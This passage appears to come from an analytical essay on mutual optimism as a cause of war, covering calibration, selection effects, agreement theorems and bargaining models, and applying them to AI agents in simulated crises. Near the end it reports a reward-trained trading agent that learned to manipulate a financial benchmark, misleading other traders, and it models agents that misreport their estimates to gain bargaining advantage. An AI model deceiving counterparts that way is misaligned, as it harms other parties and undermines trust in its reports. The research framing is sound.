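Confidence may also depend on whether someone has already decided to act. Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney proposed a "Rubicon theory" of war in 2011, named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed to begin a civil war. It draws on psychological experiments which found that people who are still deciding whether to do something tend to weigh the arguments for and against it fairly evenly. Once they have decided and are planning how to do it, they pay less attention to reasons for doubt and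 rate their abilities and their control over events more highly.

Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders go through the same change once they believe war is imminent, whether or not they wanted it. This could explain why some leaders seemed cautious months before the First World War and confident just before it began. It would also mean that confident statements from the last days of peace are poor evidence of what leaders believed when they chose their course. In Johnson and McDermott's simulated crisis, too, some of the participants' confidence in a policy may have come from choosing it.

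Confidence that rises after a government decides to mobilise can still prevent a last-minute settlement. Suppose two governments put their own chances of winning at 55% and 50% when deciding, and the combined cost of war is 20% of the prize. The optimism gap is 5%, which is less than the cost of war, so they can settle. If mobilisation raises both estimates by 10 percentage points, the gap grows to 25% and the bargaining range disappears. Optimism would then have played no part in the decision to mobilise but would have made it harder to reverse. Researchers running simulated crises with AI agents could test for a similar change by asking each agent for its odds before and after it chooses a plan.

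### From individuals to governments

Friedman's survey is strong evidence that individual officials are too certain when they answer quickly, and the wargame is weaker evidence that confident people attack more often. But governments usually decide on war after advisers have argued and agencies have written reports. Friedman cites research finding that individual biases persist in groups, and that discussion can reduce them when people have varied views but worsen them when people are like-minded. He concludes that it is not obvious whether institutions increase or reduce overconfidence. The Canadian forecasts suggest that some institutions may even overcorrect and become underconfident.

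Leaders can also ignore the careful work their institutions produce, or never ask for it. According to Friedman, senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq in 2003, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country after removing Saddam Hussein. They were right that they could remove him but wrong about what would follow. That mistake is not evidence of what Saddam expected, so a bargaining range could have existed despite it.

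## How well-calibrated opponents can both expect to win

Two sides can both expect to win without either being biased. Suppose states A and B are each either strong or weak, independently and with equal probability, and each knows only its own type. A strong state beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two states of the same type have even odds.

Suppose states A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. A strong state has a 50% chance of beating a strong opponent and a 90% chance of beating a weak one, so it puts its chances at the average, 70%. A weak state has a 10% chance against a strong opponent and a 50% chance against a weak one, so it puts its chances at 30%. Both estimates are calibrated. If 400 such crises all ended in fighting, A would be strong in about 200 of them. It would win about 50 of the 100 fights against strong opponents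 and 90 of the 100 against weak ones, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

| A | B | Crises out of 400 | A's estimate | B's estimate | Optimism gap | A's chance if both types were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 100 | 70% | 70% | 0.4 | 50% |
| Strong | Weak | 100 | 70% | 30% | 0 | 90% |
| Weak | Strong | 100 | 30% | 70% | 0 | 10% |
| Weak | Weak | 100 | 30% | 30% | −0.4 | 50% |

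The gap averages zero over all 400 crises, but it is large when both states are strong. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, two strong states each need at least 60 and cannot agree. A weak state needs only 20, so any pair that includes one can settle. If states act on their estimates, 100 of the 400 crises end in war, all of them between two strong states.

### What a record of these wars would show

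No state in the example is biased, but a historian who studied only the 100 wars would find 200 belligerents that each put their chance of winning at 70%, and half of them lost. This record would seem to support a general tendency towards overconfidence, which Johnson and colleagues describe as a long-standing explanation for why wars happen. The errors that balance the record are in the crises that ended peacefully. The 200 strong states that settled with weak ones also put their chances at 70% and would have won 90% of the time, but because they never fought, their underestimates don't appear in the record of wars.

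The pattern holds even if some wars are not between two strong states. If one in ten of the other crises also ended in war, perhaps because someone misjudged the costs, states that gave themselves a 70% chance would win about 54% of their wars.

*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for this kind of distortion. Calibrated estimates stay calibrated in a selected group of cases only if the selection carries no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the estimate. Here, whether a strong A ends up at war depends on whether B is strong, which A's estimate could not take into account.

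If A could start a war alone, and did so whenever it was strong, it would win 70% of its wars, as it expected. Half of the defenders would be strong and half weak, so their estimates before the attack would average 50%, but they would win only 30% of the time. They would look overconfident because A used its private information to choose when to fight.

Somani and colleagues found the effect in a Microsoft advertising system. A model scored how likely each advertisement was to be relevant to a search, and later stages filtered the candidates. The average calibration error was less than 2 percentage points before filtering and about 8 after, although the model had not changed. They then simulated the process on two public datasets. In one, filtering shifted the average error by less than 1 point when the filter used the same information as the score, and by about 7 points when it used information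 withheld from the score. Selecting among a system's own answers can also cause overconfidence, as *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found in 111 of 113 pairings of models.

Leaders who were certain of victory and lost were miscalibrated, and selection effects can't explain their error. A calibrated state wins every war it is certain of winning, no matter which crises end in war, so two calibrated states can't both be certain of winning the same war.

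### How large an honest disagreement can be

Calibration also limits how often opponents can disagree by a wide margin. *Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) proves that two experts with a common prior but different evidence can give estimates that differ by 50 percentage points every time. This happens if A knows nothing and always answers 50%, while B always knows who will win. B is then sure of victory in half of the crises, where the optimism gap is 0.5, and sure of defeat in the rest, where the gap is −0.5.

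Larger disagreements must be rarer. By Burdzy and Pal's formula, the estimates can differ by 60 points or more in at most 57% of cases, by 80 or more in at most 33%, and by 90 or more in at most 18%. These figures include cases of joint pessimism, which make settlement easier. Private information can therefore often eliminate the bargaining range when the combined losses from fighting are small compared with the prize, but only occasionally when they are close to its value.

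### Why most people can rationally rate themselves above average

Psychologists have often treated the finding that most people in a group rate themselves above average as proof of overconfidence. The economists Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this evidence alone cannot show overconfidence. Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), illustrates the point with drivers who learn about their skill from whether they have accidents.

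Suppose there are 300 drivers, 100 each of low, medium and high skill, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. None of them knows their own skill at first. After one period, 180 have had no accident, including 20 of low skill, 60 of medium skill and all 100 of high skill. Each of these 180 can correctly infer a 56% chance (100 in 180) of being in the top third, so 60% of the drivers have good reason to rate themselves above average. The other 120 have good reason to rate themselves below average, and the beliefs of all 300, averaged together, match the true distribution of skill.

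By the same reasoning, almost any majority of a group can each think they are probably in the top half. If 90 people out of 100 each give themselves a 55% chance of being in the top half, together they expect to fill 49.5 of its 50 places. The other 10 must then be nearly sure that they are in the bottom half.

Benoît and Dubra apply this to two rival firms, though their example also works for two armies. One rival is stronger, but neither knows which. Each takes a test that the stronger always passes and the weaker passes half the time, and sees only its own result. Both pass half the time, and each then rationally puts its chance of being the stronger at two-thirds. If the stronger rival always wins a fight, the optimism gap is one-third. Joint optimism can occur more often if the gap is smaller. If the stronger rival passes 99% of the time and the weaker 98%, both pass 97% of the time,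 but each then puts its chance of being the stronger at only slightly over 50%.

Benoît and Dubra call overconfidence "apparent" when rational people with limited information could have given the same answers. In a well-known survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 46% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 20% for skill. If each thought this at least as likely as not, at most 40% could rationally have given that answer, because at least half of them would have to be right and only 20% can be. The American drivers therefore showed some real overconfidence, though the excess was small. The Swedish drivers' answers stayed within the limits.

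This weakens the evidence from the 2006 wargame, in which players predicted their own rank among 200. They were overconfident if they gave the average of the ranks they thought possible. But they might instead have given the rank they thought they had an even chance of beating. Rational predictions of that kind could average as high as about 50th, and even the attackers' predictions averaged only about 60th.

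### Telling bias from private information

Researchers can test for bias more cleanly by asking agents for their probability of winning. In a fight without draws, the two sides' true chances add up to 100%, so they average 50%. Calibrated estimates must also average 50% over all crises, however much private information each side has. An average clearly above 50% shows bias. If researchers record only one side's estimates, this test requires symmetric contests, since attackers, for example, might really be stronger than the states they attack.

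One pair of high estimates is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a quarter of all crises in the strong-weak example produce two estimates of 70%. Over 100 randomly chosen crises, well-calibrated estimates would usually average within about 3 points of 50%, and an average of 60% would be very hard to explain by chance. This test works only if the crises weren't chosen because they ended in war, since the 100 wars in the example have an average estimate of 70%.

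In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) ran this test on 74 people at Carnegie Mellon University. After a short practice quiz, participants stated their chance of scoring in the top half on a longer one, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Their average estimate was 67%, but rational estimates could have averaged at most 52%, given how the experiment rounded the answers. Participants with perfect practice scores predicted 71% on average, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those who got three or four out of five gave nearly the same estimates, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half.

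So the criticism doesn't explain away all human overconfidence, although this experiment may exaggerate it, because overstating one's chances by 30 points cost less than 54 cents on average and some people may like betting on themselves. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) found signs of this motive. Nearly three-quarters of participants preferred a bonus based on their test performance to one based on a lottery, and some of them said this was because they wanted control.

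States can be overprecise even if their estimates average 50%. If strong states estimated 80% and weak states 20%, the average would still be 50%, but the gap between two strong states would grow from 0.4 to 0.6. Detecting this error requires comparing each confidence level with how often states at that level win.

### What AI evaluations measure

Ordinary tests of AI calibration make that comparison over all the questions researchers ask. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), for instance, compares the stated confidence of 15 models with their accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks. These tests can detect a general bias, but they do not measure calibration in the crises that end in fighting. An agent could score perfectly on them and still, like the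 strong states, win only half of the wars it gave itself a 70% chance of winning.

Grouping cases by confidence can hide errors even when there is no opponent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four sets of questions. They often found overconfidence on some kinds of question and underconfidence on others, which can cancel out in the overall figures. Their method finds such patterns from similarities among the questions. It would not help with the strong-weak example, because a strong state sees exactly the same thing whether its opponent is strong or weak, so an evaluator would need to know what the opponent knew.

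*Conversation calibration*, defined in *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), is a stricter standard that uses this information. It requires an agent's estimates to be calibrated within each group of cases where the other agent has just made a similar prediction. A strong state that estimates a 70% chance of winning regardless of its opponent's prediction fails, because it wins 50% of the time when its opponent also estimates 70% and 90% of the time when its opponent estimates 30%. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves that an agent with correct starting beliefs meets the standard if it updates them properly on everything it has seen, including the other agent's predictions.

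Developers could measure both kinds of calibration in simulated crises. They would record each agent's estimate, let the agents negotiate, and then play out the fight even if the agents had settled. In the strong-weak example, strong agents would win 70% of all fights, but only 50% of those that followed a failed negotiation. If strong agents won less than 70% of all fights, their estimates would also be biased.

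Correcting the estimates afterwards is harder. Somani and colleagues recalibrated their advertising scores on the cases that survived filtering, which removed most of the error. A developer who did the same with the strong agents would lower their estimates from 70% to 50%. Two strong agents would then demand 40 each and settle, so the wars used to make the correction would no longer happen. Somani and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. Their correction changes which cases get through the filter, so they refit it periodically.

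The discussion so far has assumed that each state keeps its initial estimate, even after its opponent refuses terms that a weak state would have accepted. An agent might instead revise its estimate during the crisis. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) compare the opponents to two players who each roll a die, see only their own number, and must both agree before they bet on who rolled higher. A player who rolls a five has good reason to feel confident, but the other player's willingness to bet is evidence about what that player rolled.

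## Why an opponent's willingness to fight should change the estimate

In Fey and Ramsay's dice game, each player also pays a small fee if the bet goes ahead. Players who look only at their own roll would accept with a four, five or six. But a player with a four should realise that the other player would also accept only with a four or more, so the best possible result is a tie, which still costs the fee. Players with fours therefore refuse. A five can then at best tie, so players with fives refuse too. The same reasoning applies to sixes, so rational players never bet, whatever they roll.

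For the same reason, Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational opponents. They build on two theorems from economics about what rational people can believe when they know something about each other's beliefs.

### Why estimates that are common knowledge must match

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

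Suppose it is common knowledge that A puts its chance of winning at 70% and that B puts A's chance at 40%. The proof that this is impossible goes as follows:

1. Take all the situations that are consistent with what is common knowledge. In every one of them, A's estimate is 70% and B's is 40%.
2. A's evidence sorts these situations into groups that A cannot tell apart. A wins 70% of the time within each group, so it wins 70% of the time overall.
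3. B's evidence sorts the same situations into different groups. A wins 40% of the time within each of these, so it wins 40% of the time overall.
4. Because of the common prior, both sides give each situation the same weight. The overall figure can't be both 70% and 40%.

Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make two sides agree. Aumann gives an example, put here in military terms, in which four situations are equally likely and A would win in the first and the fourth. A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. B can tell only whether it is the fourth. If the first situation is the real one, A puts its chance of winning at 50%, while B puts A's chance at one-third and its own at two-thirds. Each can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. But B does not know whether A knows B's number, because B cannot rule out the third situation,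 in which A would not know it.

Announcing the numbers ends the disagreement. When B announces one-third, A can rule out the fourth situation. In the third situation, A would now know it was going to lose. But A repeats its 50%, so B can rule out the third situation and move to 50% as well. The optimism gap falls from one-sixth to zero, although A never changed its number and neither side described its evidence.

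### Why nobody should accept the other side of a bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning from beliefs to actions. They consider traders who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. They prove that if each trader then receives some private information, it gives them no reason to trade again. A trader's only remaining motive is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is unfavourable. If it were common knowledge that they would all gain by trading in certain circumstances, they would already have agreed to trade whenever those circumstances arose.

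Their main example shows how much reasoning this can take. Two players consider an even-money bet, and their chances of winning depend on which of five situations they are in.

| Situation | How likely it is | Player 1's chance of winning | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
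| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, each player's evidence gives that player a two-thirds chance of winning, so players who consider only their own evidence both accept. Thinking one step ahead doesn't help player 1. Player 2 would accept in both situation 3 and situation 4, so player 2's acceptance seems to carry no information.

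Players who reason further will refuse the bet. Suppose player 1 knows that the situation is 1 or 2. Player 2 would refuse in situation 1, so if player 2 accepts, the situation must be 2, where player 1 would probably lose. Player 1 should therefore refuse whenever the situation is 1 or 2. By the same reasoning, player 2 should refuse whenever it is 4 or 5. The bet can then go ahead only in situation 3, where the odds are even, and a player who dislikes risk at all will refuse an even bet. A war at even odds is worse than an even bet because fighting also harms both sides.

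### The argument applied to war

Fey and Ramsay make these assumptions:

- Both sides have a common prior and draw every inference that their evidence allows.
- Fighting is costly, and both sides know it.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm, so either can choose a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement do not depend on which side asked for it.
- When war is about to happen, this is common knowledge.

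They prove that under these assumptions war cannot occur in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The settlement can depend on the true balance of power, and the two sides can expect different settlements.

The proof adds up what the two sides expect. Each side stands firm only if its expected share of the prize from fighting is at least its expected share from a settlement plus its costs. This must also be true on average over all the situations in which war occurs. Across those situations, the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement. With *c* and *d* as the average costs and *V* as the value of the prize, adding the two conditions gives:

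1 ≥ 1 + (*c* + *d*) / *V*

This is impossible if fighting costs anything.

Suppose that in the earlier example of strong and weak states, either side can have an even split, worth 50. Strong states value fighting at 60 and weak states at 20, so only strong states are willing to fight. When a strong state learns that its opponent is willing too, it should infer that the opponent is strong and lower its estimated chance of winning from 70% to 50%. Fighting is then worth only 40, so both states prefer the split. The optimism gap falls from 0.4 to zero, and none of the 100 wars in the earlier example takes place.

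Fey and Ramsay also explain the result using a hot line. If two countries both know they are about to fight and can still talk, at least one will want to call with a proposal the other would accept.

Fey and Ramsay allow that private information can cause war. A country might make a high demand that a weak opponent would accept, find that its opponent is strong, and have no chance to lower the demand. It then fights a war it would rather settle, so Fey and Ramsay do not count this as mutual optimism. War can also happen without any uncertainty. If a side that stands firm takes the whole prize from a side that negotiates, both will stand firm even when they agree on the odds of winning. Slantchev and the political scientist Ahmer Tarar later challenged the assumption that either side can always choose a settlement.

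### Leaders who misread the evidence

The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality. Fey and Ramsay consider leaders who ignore unpleasant news and leaders who fail to learn from the absence of news. For example, if a leader's spies always report an enemy mobilisation, the leader should conclude from hearing no report that the enemy has not mobilised, but a busy leader may remain unsure.

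Neither error can produce a war by mutual optimism if leaders never rule out the true situation and if any two sets of possibilities a leader might have in mind either do not overlap or fit one inside the other. A leader who ignores bad news can meet both conditions. This leader is too optimistic on average, but the broader estimate left after ignoring bad news averages good and bad cases correctly. War requires the leader to prefer fighting even on that estimate, and this cannot be true of both sides.

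Fey and Ramsay give an example in which the second condition fails. Four situations have probabilities of 25%, 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and A would win in the second and fourth. B cannot tell the first three apart. A recognises the second situation when it occurs, but in the first or third it thinks it might be in the second. A therefore counts its favourable situation too often. In each of the first three situations, A puts its chance of winning at 60% or more, although it wins only 43% of the time across the three. B puts its own chance at 57%. The optimism gap is at least 0.17, so war can follow if fighting costs less than 17% of the prize.

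Differing priors can have the same effect as processing evidence badly. Fey and Ramsay prove that any game between players who share a prior but process evidence badly is equivalent to one between rational players with different priors, and vice versa. An observer who saw only an agent's choices might therefore be unable to tell whether it reasoned badly or began with unusual beliefs.

Inferring an opponent's strength from its willingness to fight can remove disagreement caused by private information, but not disagreement caused by different priors. Suppose each state is convinced, whatever the evidence, that its military doctrine gives it a 65% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Two strong states that recognise each other's strength will then both estimate their chances at 65%. Each will demand 55, and no division of 100 satisfies both.

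### Whether AI agents share a prior

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson rejects an argument for common priors. The argument is that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their schools or friends. Before that influence, they would have had the same prior, so their beliefs differ only because of their later experiences. Aaronson objects that some influences set a person's starting beliefs without providing evidence. In his example, five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over possible religions.

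Two AI agents built from the same base model start out identical, so what matters is how they later came to differ. A prompt containing one side's intelligence reports gives an agent private information, which the theorems allow for. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, may instead instil beliefs without evidence. If a company rewards its agent for pressing claims, the agent may come to expect success more often without having learned anything about its opponent. An agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, might also instruct it to assume that its own side's weapons work.

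Agents from different developers have no common starting point of this kind, but their training data overlap. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) suggests that models trained largely on human-generated data may have priors close to those of humans on average, though he offers this as a reasonable assumption and does not measure it. By the same reasoning, different models would have priors close to one another's. Closeness on average might not help much in a particular crisis, since two models could agree about almost everything and still disagree about whether a new missile works.

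A shared prior doesn't have to be accurate to prevent this kind of war. Aaronson analyzes only whether agents agree with each other, not whether they are right. If two agents share a mistaken view of the odds, their optimism gap is zero and they can settle.

Agents that share a prior may still distrust each other's reasoning. Aumann notes that even people who respect each other's judgment may suspect each other of systematic biases. An agent that thinks its opponent is overconfident has good reason to treat the opponent's willingness to fight as weaker evidence of strength.

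### Costs, consent and warning

An agent can also violate the other assumptions because of how its developer built or deployed it. Fey and Ramsay's contradiction depends on each side taking costs into account. If a company scores its agent only on the prizes it wins, the agent acts as if *c* were zero. If both agents do this, the final inequality becomes 1 ≥ 1, which is not a contradiction, so peace is no longer guaranteed.

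The theorem also does not apply where one agent can start a fight alone. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, for instance, the victim of an attack had no chance to settle. Fey and Ramsay accept that when one side can start a war alone, some wars will occur in which only that side is optimistic. Automated cyberattacks could be similar if they happen too fast for both sides to know a fight is coming. The theorem fits much better when two companies' agents exchange offers for a week before a lawsuit.

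### Testing whether language models make the inference

These results concern ideal reasoners, so they cannot show whether language models learn from an opponent's choices. The dice game would make a cheap test because different depths of reasoning lead to different decisions:

| How the agent reasons | Rolls on which it accepts the bet |
|---|---|
| It considers only its own roll | 4, 5 or 6 |
| It assumes that its opponent considers only the opponent's own roll | 6 |
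| It assumes that both players reason fully | None |

An agent in the second row refuses with a five because, against a four, five or six, it is equally likely to win, tie or lose, and it would still pay the fee. Accepting with a six can be reasonable, since it is profitable against a naive opponent. Researchers would therefore need to ask the agent what it expects its opponent to do. They should also disguise the game as a crisis or a lawsuit, because a model may have seen the dice version in its training data.

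Researchers could also compare an agent's estimates before and after it learns that its opponent is willing to fight. In the strong-weak example, the estimate should fall from 70% to 50%. Aaronson describes how far a stated opinion should move a rational listener. If Bob puts the chance of an event at 5% and Alice then says 90%, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%. An agent that moved only a few points would be updating too little, unless it had a reason to distrust the speaker.

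### How much communication agreement takes

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible situations will eventually agree if they keep telling each other their current estimates. But for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree. The final estimate can also differ from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence, although such cases are rare.

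Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite exchange of estimates could be the beginning of a rational conversation. A developer who sees two agents repeat "70%" and "60%" for 20 rounds therefore cannot conclude from the transcript alone that either reasons badly. But if one agent says it is certain to win and the other does not immediately agree, they cannot both be rational and know that the other is rational.

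Aaronson calculated that two agents with a common prior need at most 1/(*δε*²) messages to bring their estimates within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The difference between the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning equals the optimism gap. If the losses from fighting would equal 20% of the prize, the agents need only get within 20 percentage points of each other, and 250 messages are enough to do this with 90% probability. Getting within 10 points could take 1,000. The limit does not depend on how much the agents know. While a large disagreement remains likely, each message tends to move the listener's estimate substantially, and this cannot continue for long because estimates must stay between 0% and 100%. Software agents could exchange 250 short messages quickly, though human diplomats might not have time for that many rounds.

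Working out the right estimate to send is harder. Aaronson gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power but says it is impractical because its running time grows exponentially as the agents demand closer agreement. Nayebi calculates that a similar procedure, for two agents that share a prior and need only get within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, would take a number of steps with about 26 billion digits. That many steps would guarantee the result in every possible case and make the agents almost indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, so the calculation does not show that rough agreement is usually this difficult. In the strong-weak example, each side needs to learn only one fact.

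Without a common prior, even the number of messages can become very large. Nayebi's limit for two agents with unlimited computing power grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. If 30 yes-or-no facts could affect the outcome of a war, there are about a billion situations. Nayebi's agents exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then adopt it. Adopting it is plausible in the setting Nayebi studies, where an AI system is trying to learn what a human wants, but a rival might refuse a prior that weakened its bargaining position.

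### Opponents who gain by lying

All these results about exchanging estimates assume honest agents. Aumann says that two people's estimates become common knowledge if they share them and trust each other. Nayebi warns that agents that do not cooperate can only make agreement less efficient, and might prevent it.

Suppose states in the strong-weak example report their estimates and divide the prize according to the odds that the reports imply. Matching reports split it 50–50, and different reports give 90 to the state that claims to be strong and 10 to the other. If its opponents are honest, a weak state that truthfully reports 30% gets 10 against a strong opponent and 50 against a weak one, or 30 on average. If it claims 70%, it gets 50 or 90, or 70 on average. Every weak state therefore has a reason to claim 70%, and once they all do, the reports carry no information. Strong states then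 keep their original estimate of 70% and prefer fighting to an even split.

Willingness to fight is harder to fake than a report, because a weak state that bluffs may end up in a war it will probably lose. Some weak states may still stand firm, though. If a quarter of them do, 80% of the opponents that stand firm are strong, and a strong state facing such an opponent should put its chance of winning at 58%. Two strong states would then demand 48 each and could still settle. If more than a third of weak states stand firm, the estimate stays above 60% and the bargaining range between two strong states disappears. The calculation is the same whether the weak states are bluffing or have overrated themselves.

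In Fey and Ramsay's model, weak states gain nothing by bluffing because the settlement is the same whichever side asks for it. If asking for a settlement means accepting worse terms, a weak state has a reason to stand firm, so its opponent can learn less from its apparent willingness to fight.

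## How private information can still lead rational opponents to war

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 proof depends on either side being able to get a settlement by asking for it. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that nobody in a real crisis has that power. A state that wants peace has to offer terms its opponent prefers to fighting, and it may offer too little if it doesn't know how strong the opponent is.

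### Gambling on a low offer

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. B is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. B knows which, but A does not. War is therefore worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one. A makes a single offer, and if B rejects it they fight. A has two sensible options:

- Offer B 0.5. Both types accept, and A keeps 0.5.
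- Offer B 0.1. A weak B accepts, and A keeps 0.9. A strong B rejects, and A fights a war that it has a 40% chance of winning, which is worth 0.3.

If *q* is the chance that B is strong, the low offer gives A an average of 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.9 − 0.6*q*. This is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is below two-thirds.

| Chance that B is strong | A's average from the low offer | A's payoff from the high offer | What A offers | Risk of war |
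|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

If B is strong and war follows, both sides would have done better with any settlement giving B between 0.5 and 0.7. A risks war because the low offer gains it 0.4 if B is weak and loses it only 0.2 if B is strong. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off.

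In general, A gambles when *q* is below *d* / (*d* + *c*), where *d* is the difference between the two types' chances of winning and *c* is the combined costs as a share of the prize. Here the threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. If each side's costs doubled to 0.2, the threshold would fall to 50%. If a secret weapon raised a strong B's chances of winning to 90%, the threshold would rise to 78%, so A would gamble even when B was probably strong.

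### Why A might not get a second chance

Once B rejects the low offer, A knows that B is strong. A would now rather offer 0.5 than fight, but the model does not allow another offer. For this reason, Fey and Ramsay (2007) did not count such wars as cases of mutual optimism.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that A can stay optimistic after a rejection if B could be more than two types. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of winning, with the same costs. A's best single offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. If B rejects it, A thinks the middle and strongest types are equally likely. If A can make one more offer, it will offer 0.4, which the middle type accepts and the strongest rejects, because the chance of saving 0.25 compared with an offer both would accept is worth the risk of war.

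They also reply that unlimited offers would change how both sides behave. If a weak B expected a rejection to bring a better offer, it would reject 0.1 too, and A would learn nothing from the rejection. Slantchev and Tarar analyse a game in which the side that is satisfied with the status quo can keep negotiations going even after its opponent chooses war. That side never concedes anything, because its opponent cannot fight without its consent.

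They find the same problem in the 2007 model. Suppose two equally matched states each value war at 0.25, and the available settlement gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but the first can force it to accept 0.2 by choosing to negotiate. Peace in this example doesn't depend on either side's beliefs about the odds, since both know them exactly.

Slantchev and Tarar still regard war as a joint result. In their model, war occurs only if A makes a low offer and B rejects it, and A could have avoided war by offering more. They deny only that A can have peace on any terms it likes.

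Whether AI agents get a second chance to reach a deal would depend on the dispute. Two companies' agents can usually keep negotiating after one files a lawsuit. But if an agent will cut off a service at midnight unless it receives an acceptable offer, the other side may not learn that the threat was real until it is too late to make one.

### Why strength is hard to prove

A weak B has an incentive to bluff in the risk-return example too. A offers 0.1 if it thinks the chance that B is weak is more than a third, but a weak B would get 0.5 if it could persuade A that the chance is lower.

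Slantchev and Tarar use this incentive to explain why results about betting do not apply to war. Someone with a good hand wants to look weak so that the other player will take the bet, and someone with a bad hand declines the bet. In a crisis, the strong side would prefer concessions to a fight, so it wants to show its strength, and the weak side wants to look strong too.

To convince an opponent that it is strong, a side may have to do something a weak side would not dare to copy, such as mobilising troops in a way that creates a real risk of war. Mutual optimism can therefore also cause war by leading both sides to take such risks, each trying to correct what it sees as the other's overconfidence.

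Sides also hide strength because revealing it can make it less useful. A surprise weapon works less well against an opponent that has prepared for it, and a government that lets inspectors count its missiles also shows them where the missiles are. An opponent that sees no sign of this strength may offer too little or, as Slantchev and Tarar note, build a force too small to deter an attack.

Artificial agents can learn to mislead one another without being told to. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent that learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Its developers rewarded it only for profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark in a way that misled other traders about market conditions. They warn that more capable AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because these failures come from agents' incentives rather than a lack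 of ability. A more capable A would still make the low offer in the example, since it is the right choice given what A knows.

### Fey and Ramsay's reply

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, deny that this model shows mutual optimism. They point out that only A is uncertain, and ask how B can be optimistic when it knows the true odds.

They also call Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism circular. Slantchev and Tarar claim that in their model war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. They count A as optimistic when *q* is low enough that A makes the low offer, and B as optimistic when it is strong. Since war happens exactly when A makes the low offer and B is strong, the claim is true by definition.

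The circularity objection seems the stronger of the two, because one side's error can produce the whole optimism gap. For bargaining games, Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism as having no division that satisfies both sides, given what each believes. In the example, if *q* is 60%, A puts its own chance of winning at 56% and needs at least 0.46, while a strong B needs 0.5. These demands total 0.96, so some division would satisfy both sides, and the example doesn't meet the definition. A still makes the low offer because it hopes for more, and a strong B fights.

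By this definition, A and a strong B are mutually optimistic if A puts *q* below 50%, and they then always fight. If *q* is between 50% and 67%, they fight without being mutually optimistic. Private information causes the war in both cases, but it closes the bargaining range only in the first.

Fey and Ramsay then give both sides private information. In the earlier example of strong and weak states, suppose A makes one offer and fighting costs each side slightly less than 10% of the prize. They prove that a strong B then rejects every offer from either type of A. A weak A and a strong B therefore go to war, even though their initial estimates of 30% and 70% agree. A strong B cannot tell whether a demanding offer comes from a strong A or a bluffing weak one.

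They also show that Slantchev and Tarar's exact match between optimism and war fails if there is even a tiny chance that A is slightly stronger or weaker than B thinks. But the extra wars involve a weak B and become vanishingly rare as B's uncertainty shrinks, so an approximate match would still hold.

### When either side can attack alone

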